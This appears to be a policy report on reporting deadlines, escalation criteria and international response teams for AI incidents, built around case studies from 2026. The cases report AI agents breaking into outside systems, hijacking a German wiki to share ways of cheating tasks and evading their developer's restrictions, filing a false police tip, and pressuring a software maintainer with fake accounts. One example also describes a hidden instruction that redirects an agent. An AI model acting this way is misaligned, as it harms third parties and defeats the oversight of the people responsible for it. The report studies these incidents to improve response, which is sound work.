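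OpenAI gave prompt notice of the breach, but it is unclear whether European law required it to. Herbosch and his co-author think the breach was reportable, but Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The exemption is harder to apply to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on the market.

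OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. The first visit began on July 29, ten days after the alert (METR, 2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the groups published their findings on August 26. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

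The outside investigators looked mostly at the week of July 7 to 13. METR took no payment, but it agreed to leave out OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problems. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents did but not why OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert. Investigations that a company invites tend to have such limits, and here they excluded the part most relevant to reporting rules.

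### Three months to reach the Australian government

On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing older agent activity because of the Hugging Face breach, and emailed the agency that runs the portal on September 10. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, counts 84 days between the intrusion and the email, about 58 of them before OpenAI noticed and about 26 after.

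If OpenAI had sent its preliminary findings within 72 hours of noticing the incident, the agency would have received them around August 18, about 23 days sooner. This is the clearest case in which a short deadline would have led to an earlier report. The agent's intrusion had ended long before then, but the agency could have started looking sooner for the weakness that allowed it, which other intruders might also have found.

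The government also responded slowly. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. They told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 12 days after the email arrived. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes internal emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. A deadline for the company would not have shortened those 12 days. But if it had led OpenAI to report in August, the government, even with the same delay, would have asked its first question around August 30, more than three weeks earlier than it did.

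The intrusion also probably would not have triggered a 72-hour law written like New York's, because nobody was injured.

### A false tip and 20 visa applications

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026).

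Anthropic noticed the false homicide tip from its AI in late September. The company told the Philadelphia police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and the police announced the incident two days later. They criticized the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

*An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. If detectives had acted on it, they would most likely have done so in July or August, when nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The main limit was how long the tip took to detect, and a 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by four to 13 days, depending on which date "late September" refers to.

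Detection probably mattered in the visa case as well. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, filing 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

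Anthropic reported the applications to the government and disclosed them in October. It is unclear when the company first noticed them. If it had caught them in May, it could have prevented the ones in August, whether or not it told anyone. A reporting deadline might have helped if the company knew in May and let the model continue, but nothing public suggests that this happened.

### A wiki full of messages between agents

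OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, and left each other messages about how to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions. Simon Willison, a programmer who summarized the researchers' findings, dates the first posts to May 24. A moderator began deleting them as spam on June 2. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week and saved backup copies to get around the deletions. The activity stopped on June 22, except for a last burst in early July.

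Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down in June, though the tests may simply have ended. Outside researchers found the messages in late August. OpenAI officials had already known for weeks, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter that made the incident public on September 4. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after that report, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

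OpenAI eventually filed an incident report with the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article also argues that no reporting deadline clearly applies to agents that misbehave without causing measurable harm. US law has the same gap, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026) in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

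The moderator saw the problem two weeks before it became much worse but could not have known that the spam came from OpenAI. A public contact point for identifying an agent's activity and tracing it to the developer might have helped more than any deadline. Even after OpenAI confirmed the takeover, the people affected were not reliably notified. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected sites, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

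### Break-ins during safety tests

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta made a similar announcement. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* explains that both companies had mistakenly given their agents internet access. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

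Anthropic told the European Commission about the break-ins before it told the public, but it is impossible to tell how quickly it reported them without knowing when they happened and when they were discovered. The timing of the announcements fits the earlier observation that developers look for a problem after hearing that another company has had it.

In July, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute were running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted.

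The full account came at least two months after the test, although a September GovAI brief had already mentioned what was apparently the same incident. A deadline for telling the government would have been pointless here, since a government body had run the test. The project's maintainer was the one who needed a prompt warning. Reporting laws that apply only to developers would not require a government tester to warn anyone, so a good rule would cover whoever operates the agent.

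### Grok and the uncoordinated response

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Grok was soon producing thousands of these images an hour. Many appeared publicly on the social network X, so governments could learn about them without a confidential report.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how each government then acted on its own.

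| Government | Response | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | Demanded a compliance report | January 2 |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve internal documents | January 8 |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | January 10 |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | January 11 |
| Britain | Opened an investigation under its online safety law | January 12 |
| California | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | January 16 |
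| France | Searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider inquiry | February 3 |
| Brazil | Prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualized images | Early 2026 |

On January 14, about three weeks after the images began to spread, X said it would block this use of Grok in places where it was illegal. People elsewhere could still create the images. Just Security blames the lack of a channel for governments to act together and proposes a network of AI safety institutes that would exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours.

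In this case, the governments needed a shared demand and a way to enforce it. Faster data exchange would have made little difference, because every government already knew the essential facts. Nobody needed a technical team to contain the harm, since xAI could have switched the feature off everywhere at once. The governments' separate actions did put pressure on xAI, and a joint demand in the first week might have achieved more in less time. But even a well-coordinated group would have had trouble forcing a change in countries whose laws allowed the images.

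### Detection delay and reporting delay

The next table compares the delays, treating "mid-August" as August 15 and "late September" as September 21 to 30.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to first notice | Event to publication | Time saved by a 72-hour limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 11 days | 1 day | 13 days | None |
| Medicare portal | About 58 days | About 26 days | 98 days | About 23 days |
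| Philadelphia tip | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days | 83 days | 4 to 13 days |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | 103 days | Unknown |
| US visa forms | Unknown | Unknown | At least a month after the last applications | Unknown |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK institute's test | Unknown | Unknown | At least two months to the full account | Unknown |
| Grok | Unknown | No notice needed | None | None |

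The Hugging Face row is based on the July 8 escape, the July 19 alert and OpenAI's announcement. In the three cases with complete dates, detection took 69% to 92% of the time from the event to the first notice. The Medicare figures are close to the averages in the sample of pre-GDPR British data breaches.

A 24-hour limit would have saved two more days than a 72-hour limit in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but better monitoring could have saved weeks. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' June activity at the end of that month, it might have told Australia in early July, even with a lenient reporting deadline.

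The result for Hugging Face depends heavily on which alert counts as detection. If detection is dated to June 27 instead of July 19, OpenAI took 23 days to tell anyone outside the company, and a 72-hour limit would have cut that by 20 days. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the June alert concerned its own systems and that the breach of Hugging Face had not happened yet. A regulator interested in preventing breaches would answer that it wants reports before a breach happens.

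### How far to trust these cases

Eight cases are too few to support an average, and most of them are not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because of the Hugging Face breach, and other developers announced their own break-ins soon afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic built the models in seven of the eight cases, but that may reflect how closely people have examined those two companies more than how often their agents misbehave.

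Much of the chronology also comes from the developers, who have an interest in how it looks. They decide which alert counts as detection. A phrase such as "late September" can cover more than a week, which matters when the proposed deadline is one to three days. Hugging Face and the Australian government provided independent dates for parts of their cases, but no outsider has published a full account of when OpenAI's staff first understood what the agents were doing.

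The table omits incidents that nobody has noticed and those that companies have noticed but kept quiet about. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites without permission, and a researcher who looked for such activity told the news agency, "We have no idea how much is out there." The missing incidents probably make both delays look shorter than they are, because an intrusion that stays hidden for two years can't yet appear in a table of cases from 2026.

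Advocates of a 24-hour deadline most fear an emergency in which harm is already spreading quickly across many organizations when the developer notices it. None of the eight cases closely resembles this. The agents inside OpenAI on July 19 came closest, but OpenAI could switch off its own models. The cases therefore show little about how much an early report would help if a developer could not switch off the models involved.

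## Testing the rules for calling in international help

After an authority receives a report, someone has to decide whether to involve other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Francesca Gomez and colleagues propose a rule for that decision and try it on ten real incidents. Researchers have also rehearsed AI emergencies with government officials. These tests have exposed weaknesses in the rules, but they have not shown that anyone could classify a new incident correctly on its first day.

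### Eight checks and three outcomes

The framework is a checklist with three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilizing an international response. "Alert" means sending other countries information or offering them support. "Discard" means taking no international action, though the developer or a national authority may still act.

| Check | Question | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cause | Was an AI system part of the cause? | Discard after a confident no; investigate further after an uncertain one |
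| 2. Scope | Is the system in an excluded field? | Always continue, because the framework excludes no field |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has one of three especially dangerous events occurred? | Escalate if yes |
| 4. Pattern | Did a recent incident have the same root cause? | If yes, add up the harm from the whole group |
| 5. Harm | Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? | Escalate if yes |
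| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two countries, or is it still spreading across borders? | Escalate if it has occurred in two, or if stopping the spread needs foreign action or the harm is irreversible; alert for other cross-border spread |
| 7. Permanence | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate if yes |
| 8. Near miss | Would a narrowly averted event have reached level 4, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | Alert if both are true; otherwise discard |

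Gomez and colleagues chose these checks from 27 candidates. They left out intent because responders rarely know it at first. In the hospital example, an assessor could therefore finish the checklist without deciding whether a person had told the agent to log in.

Taken literally, the spread check escalates far too many incidents, because it requires only confirmed harm in two countries, however slight. A chatbot that quoted the wrong refund to one customer in France and another in Germany would meet this test. Adding a minimum severity level would fix this.

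The assessor must also judge whether the affected country can cope alone, which is hard in an emergency. Gomez and colleagues suggest that governments rate their own capacity in advance, as countries already do every year under the International Health Regulations.

They measure permanence with a number, *D*, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. The assessor estimates it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technical system and repairing the damage to society. On the first day, the assessor uses the worst value that fits the known facts, because treating permanent harm as minor could waste the only chance to limit it. But an incident passes the yes-or-no test for permanence if "any portion" of the harm is irreversible, and there is no cutoff for *D*. An incident with a *D* of 0.01 therefore passes just as one with a *D* of 1 does,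 and the result depends on whether the consequences cross a border.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Three events lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone or something has taken the weights of a model that could significantly help people cause harm, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
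- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents.

The list works like the one in the health regulations of diseases that must always be reported. Gomez and colleagues justify it with three conditions that must all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm it causes. For example, a developer may know that a thief has its model but never learn what the thief does with it.

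In the earlier example of stolen weights, the theft itself would justify escalating the incident, four weeks before the patient's death entitled the American states to a report. Staff would still have to judge whether the model could "significantly" help people cause harm. A developer could decide this in advance by listing which of its models qualify.

### Ten incidents on paper

Gomez and colleagues worked through ten publicly reported cases, then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome changed. Five cases led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

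| Case | Outcome | What made it hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account |
| Grok's sexualized images | Escalate | Each image alone fell below the severity threshold |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Little harm occurred, but thieves could have used about 1.5 million access tokens |
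| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | It has no start date, and AI is one of many possible causes in each case |
| Agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | Nobody identified the agent's operator or model |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | The alleged harm was extreme, but the use was military |
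| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter in Canada | Discard | The chatbot's monitoring flagged the danger, but AI did not cause it |
| Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Only intelligence work and journalism connected its parts |
| Russian effort to plant false stories in AI training data | Escalate | Stopping the culprits would not remove the stories from trained models |

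Small changes in the facts often changed the outcome. If criminals had used the Moltbook tokens to move money, the case would have gone from alert to escalate. If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot helped to make the ricin, the case would have gone straight from discard to escalate. The accused man's chat records could have shown whether it did, but police and OpenAI would have held them, and neither was likely to share them with an international body.

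At least two of the three discards do not follow from the written rules. Gomez and colleagues rejected the military case as out of scope, although their scope check excludes no field. They say that without this exclusion, the case would have met several immediate triggers and reached level 5. In the ricin case, an uncertain answer about AI's role should have led to further investigation under the rules. Gomez and colleagues ask whether such cases need a "hold" status.

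The alert about the software maintainer is also doubtful. Gomez and colleagues decided that the developer could still intervene, but nobody knew who the developer was, so it is hard to see how anyone had *confirmed* that the agent could be shut down. A strict reading of the rules would have required immediate escalation.

They also give conflicting reasons for some results. In one passage, they write that the severity check caught the Grok case once they added up the harm from all the images. In another, they write that the case never reached level 4 and escalated only because it crossed borders. If the second account is right, the framework would miss a similar wave of abuse confined to one country. The severity scale measures damage such as deaths and financial losses much better than humiliation or distress, and it makes no adjustment for child victims.

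Gomez and colleagues chose the cases, answered the questions and assessed the results themselves. Nobody outside the team checked the answers against an independent judgment of what should have happened, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might answer differently. Two of the ten cases also overlap, because the planting of false stories was part of the Russian influence campaign. The sample cannot be used to estimate how many routine incidents would cause a false alarm, since all ten cases were notable enough to attract attention.

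The test is still useful for finding faults. If a rule's own designers apply it inconsistently when they have no deadline, a duty officer at 3 a.m. would probably have more trouble with it.

### Four reasons that rules miss incidents

The team identified four weaknesses from the walkthroughs and a comparison of existing laws. Only a shorter version of the study presents the fourth as a separate pattern.

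| Weakness | Example | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule waits for confirmed harm | A developer sees a theft of weights but not the attack that follows | Immediate triggers |
| The rule considers each incident separately | Thousands of abusive images each seem minor | Group incidents with a shared cause |
| The rule uses legal terms that staff cannot quickly test | "Infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | Agree on measurable signs in advance |
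| The rule expects an event with a beginning and an end | Chatbots affect vulnerable users every week | Watch for an abnormal rise |

Anyone can find the first three in the wording of the laws, so the case for them depends little on the ten-incident test. The remedies are harder to support because they need definitions and data that mostly do not exist yet.

Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a technical component if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window would be about 60 days for incidents that share a type of use and 90 for the same behavior in different models. A single developer can check for technical links, but only a central body with data from several companies could find most of the others.

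Even that body might have missed the Russian campaign. Three of the campaign's four parts left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems, and investigators connected the parts months or years later, after the time limits had passed. The framework has no way to reopen a group when new evidence arrives.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* recommends working out who can see what information at each stage of an incident before writing more triggers. If a rule depends on a patient's medical outcome, shortening the developer's deadline from 72 hours to 24 will not help it see the hospital's records.

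### Harm without a starting date

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused them. But if it did cause some of them, the harm occurs in many countries every week, and the spread check would trigger escalation permanently, making it no more useful than a check that never triggers it.

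Gomez and colleagues propose treating such harm the way banks treat fraud. A bank expects some losses and reacts when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, companies and governments would first agree on common categories of harm, then continuously measure the harm in each, and then decide how large an increase should trigger a report.

Suppose the tolerance is 20% above the baseline. A report would be due once another 100,000 people a week showed these signs, based on OpenAI's estimate. But if the company recalculated the baseline every month, the rate could rise by 2% a month, or about 27% in a year, without ever triggering a report. A fixed baseline would trigger one.

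A tolerance also implies that the existing level of harm is acceptable, which a developer should not decide alone. Companies do not measure the same thing, either. OpenAI counts users with signs of a mental health crisis, while a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude looked for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to do so, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. With a baseline, that increase could have counted as a reportable event.

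Such trends belong with a health or consumer regulator, which can study the numbers over several months.

### The Hugging Face breach after one day

Gomez and colleagues published their framework before the Hugging Face breach, so they could not have designed the rules to fit that incident. Suppose somebody at OpenAI had worked through the checklist on July 19, the day of the alert that led the company to investigate.

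| Check | Answer on the first day | What the assessor would still need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Yes, with high confidence | Nothing |
| Scope | Continue | Nothing |
| Immediate triggers | No sign of weapons help; weight theft and loss of control unclear | Whether any agent had copied weights, and whether OpenAI could stop them all |
| Pattern | Yes, with the alerts of June 27 and July 5 | Whether there were other intrusions |
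| Harm | Yes, to OpenAI's own systems; probably below level 4 | That the agents had entered Hugging Face, and what they had read or changed there |
| Spread | Unclear | Which other organizations and countries the agents had affected |
| Permanence | Unclear | Whether the agents had copied private data |
| Near miss | Probably yes | How much worse the outcome could have been |

The result depends on how the assessor treats the unknowns. Agents were still active inside OpenAI that day, so a strict assessor would say the company had not confirmed it could shut them down, and would escalate at the third check. An assessor who assumed the best would reach the near-miss check and send an alert.

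The pattern check would also have been incomplete. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal had happened 31 days earlier, at the edge of the time limit for a shared technical cause and well within the limit for shared behavior, but OpenAI did not discover it until August.

An alert would probably have been more useful, because other developers could have searched their own logs sooner and OpenAI did not need foreign help to switch off its models. The framework would work better if uncertainty about control led to an immediate alert, and the case was escalated if the developer could not confirm control within, say, 24 hours. Waiting to escalate would make less sense for stolen weights, because the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy.

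The break-in during the UK AI Security Institute's tests would raise a different problem, because the third trigger, like the reporting laws, concerns only the developer, and the institute was running the test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) describes "novel and potentially deceptive" behavior by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

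### Exercises with officials

A tabletop exercise tests the people who would use such rules by having them discuss a simulated emergency as new information arrives, without touching real systems.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The research organization RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a crisis involving AI.

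The American exercises have a similar form. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security, and had to recommend a response. RAND designed the wider series around acute national or economic security crises. Running one scenario four times is a good idea, because the outcome of a single session may depend more on the players than on the problem.

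The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a workshop in Washington where participants faced uncertain intelligence about a possible loss of control. That is closer to the first day of a real incident than a scenario in which everyone knows that an AI system is responsible. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency's first AI exercise, a four-hour session in 2024 with more than 50 experts, simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, SecurityWeek reported. Participants practiced sharing information between companies and government, which would also matter if an AI agent were the attacker.

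Local emergency-call and police officials have also taken part in an exercise, after which the director of the Center for AI Policy concluded that the threat from AI "is outpacing our preparedness" (*CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*). The center campaigns for stronger AI policy, so this is weak evidence of how prepared the officials were. A record of how long they took to recognize the problem and whom they called would be more informative.

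*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026), leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them, most likely after a huge cyberattack. Preparing for public anger is sensible, but it does not test whether a company can stop an agent or reach the right government office.

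Experts at The Future Society's London session, part of its Athens Roundtable, said that many AI response plans are untested, whereas aviation and nuclear safety require regular exercises. The session's summary recommends that companies show they can respond to incidents before they release high-risk systems. These points had notable support in the discussion but did not come from a survey. The Australian government's inbox, which is checked once a day, fits the experts' description of an untested plan.

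Developers could supply better scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method that traces how failures of control can lead to harm, and suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for use in exercises. Developers know their systems best, but they should not choose all the scenarios, since they might leave out their most embarrassing failures.

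Cabinet-level exercises usually begin after the leaders have assembled. They can show whether ministers ask sensible questions, but not whether a junior official would have recognized the incident and called them. The paper test by Gomez and colleagues covers the earlier decision to call ministers, but it uses facts that often took months to emerge.

A better test would combine the two. Several national offices would independently classify an incident from the same first-day facts, such as those available to OpenAI on July 19, before seeing what came out later. In 2011, researchers did something similar with invented disease outbreaks and learned how often officials disagreed. Including some routine AI failures would also show how often the rules would cause false alarms.

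## Designs for an international AI response team

No international team for AI emergencies exists yet. Proposals range from a telephone line between two governments to a new global agency. The most practical one for the next few years is probably a shared roster of experts from the AI safety institutes of allied countries. Such a team could start work fairly soon, but it would depend on national authorities to secure its access to a company's systems and to act on its advice.

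### From a telephone line to a new agency

In September 2024, scientists and policy experts met in Venice to discuss how to prevent AI disasters. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they proposed international "emergency preparedness agreements". Each country's AI safety authority would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires (warning signs that require a response) and preparing contingency plans. The agreements would not create a shared response team. Leading Chinese experts signed the statement, so the idea has support among scientists on both sides of the US-China rivalry in AI.

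Just Security proposes a standing Rapid Response Network that would exchange data but have no response team to deploy. Its members would be the institutes of Britain, Canada, the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States, along with their Chinese counterpart. They would have a binding duty to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border.

The same article proposes notification agreements between pairs or groups of governments. A government that received a warning would have to respond as far as its own laws allowed, and the agreement would set a minimum response that every signatory could manage. A good precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start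 a war. Neither had to admit inspectors or trust the other very much. Covering unexplained incidents would be just as useful in an AI agreement, because a government may have to send its warning before anyone knows why an agent acted as it did.

The proposal closest to a real team comes from the British think tank Chatham House. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, hosted by the institutes' international network. The teams would diagnose the threat, help contain it and coordinate the response across borders. At home, each institute would have a formal role in a crisis in addition to its research.

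Wilkinson and colleagues expect little binding cooperation between the United States and China until a crisis forces it, so they want governments to have draft agreements ready. They point to the 2016 agreement to cut back the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A draft of that agreement had existed for years. The nuclear conventions of 1986 also support their argument. Governments finished them five months after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on notification and mutual assistance. A draft agreement on AI response teams could settle immunity, confidentiality and costs before anyone needs a team.

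The most ambitious design is an agency modeled on the IAEA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like it. Just Security treats such an agency as a later step because, it says, the IAEA took a decade to create. The IAEA actually took less than four years, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to the agency's start in July 1957, but that is still a long time in AI. Most of the IAEA's inspection work came later.

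About 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a different kind of body in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). It would set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, and keep a registry of significant incidents that would eventually become public. This might prevent some emergencies, but a registry does not help anyone respond to one in progress.

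### The US-Chinese incident line

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a US proposal for a system through which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Relations between the two countries were poor. Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless.

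Two days before the announcement, CNN had also reported that a US military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship, according to Wang Zhiyuan's commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realized that the report was baseless. Neither government has publicly connected this episode to the line.

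An incident line probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because the officers who believed the report would not have warned China that they were coming. But if they had boarded the ship, the line could have carried a quick explanation. A technical team would have had little to do in either case.

The US and Chinese presidents ended their summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but on September 26 both governments said they would set up an AI safety channel (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. She regards it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals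 less likely to stumble into a conflict.

By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In September, Wang had described a more basic disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious threat. China wanted reciprocal terms and did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

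The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). There seems to be no public announcement that the incident line has opened. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3 (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026).

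Earlier communication lines between the United States and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Governments sometimes refuse to answer to show anger. A line between low-level technical staff might be easier to keep open during a dispute than one between ministers.

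Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides need designated contacts, agreed categories of incidents and emergency procedures. Another expert pointed out that the plan leaves out companies. If Beijing called about an American AI agent, the duty officer in Washington would still have to find someone at the agent's developer who could stop it.

### Institutes, spies and national guides

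Britain also wants a direct line to China, but so far it has only appealed for one. In a speech on December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said the two countries could agree on "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" despite their other differences (Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

The institutes' existing network works on testing models, and The Future Society recommends that it also help develop incident reporting standards that work across borders. The network's members have run joint tests, and several have agreements with developers, which would help a response team. But governments can interrupt that cooperation. The Trump administration had blocked American developers from giving Britain's institute early access to their models and lifted the block only in October, Reuters reported. An international team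 that relied on the same cooperation could also lose its access.

Some countries have written guides for their own organizations. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) grades a system on observability, which is how well people can follow its state, decisions and data, and controllability, which is how well they can stop or change what it does. In one of its invented cases, a hidden instruction in an outside report makes a company's agent ship goods without authorization at night. The companies involved blame each other, nobody finds the cause, and managers return to manual work. With better monitoring and control, the system would have blocked the commands and the warehouse would have kept running.

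The Japanese institute also imagines a shared platform where developers would register details of their systems and prepare containment measures in advance. A foreign team could use this information to quickly understand the system involved in an incident. The platform is only a concept, and its contents would be just as useful to an attacker.

China has gone further in placing AI within its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China's response guide for generative AI divides incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery, the same phases China uses for floods and epidemics. China's national CSIRT, CNCERT,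 helped publish the country's AI safety framework. CNCERT would be a natural contact for foreign responders, who already know how to work with such teams.

### Who may call, and who must agree

The government of any affected country should be able to call in the team. Affected countries include the one where the agent caused harm, the developer's home country and any country whose data centers the agent used. If only the developer's government could call in the team, it could keep an embarrassing incident quiet. Companies and members of the public should be able to report an incident to the team directly, but a government should make the formal request for help.

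The team can study public evidence, or logs that a victim gives it, without anyone else's permission. To enter a building or a company's network, it needs consent from both the government and the company, and asking for both in an emergency would waste hours. A government could avoid this delay by requiring large developers and cloud companies to sign standard access terms in advance. The team would then need only the government's approval during an incident.

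A rule that governments must answer a request for entry within six hours, and give reasons for any refusal, would put some pressure on them and be easier to agree on than a right to enter without consent. That right would be stronger on paper, but no state has ever used the similar power in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and negotiators could spend years on a power that governments would be afraid to invoke.

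### Skills and access

A first team could have as few as five people, the minimum for the chemical weapons mission. It would need an intrusion investigator, a specialist in how AI agents behave, a cloud engineer, a lawyer, and an expert in whatever the agent has damaged. A power grid and a hospital need different experts, so the roster has to be much larger than the team. The team should also bring AI models that it can run on its own machines, since Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyze the attack against it.

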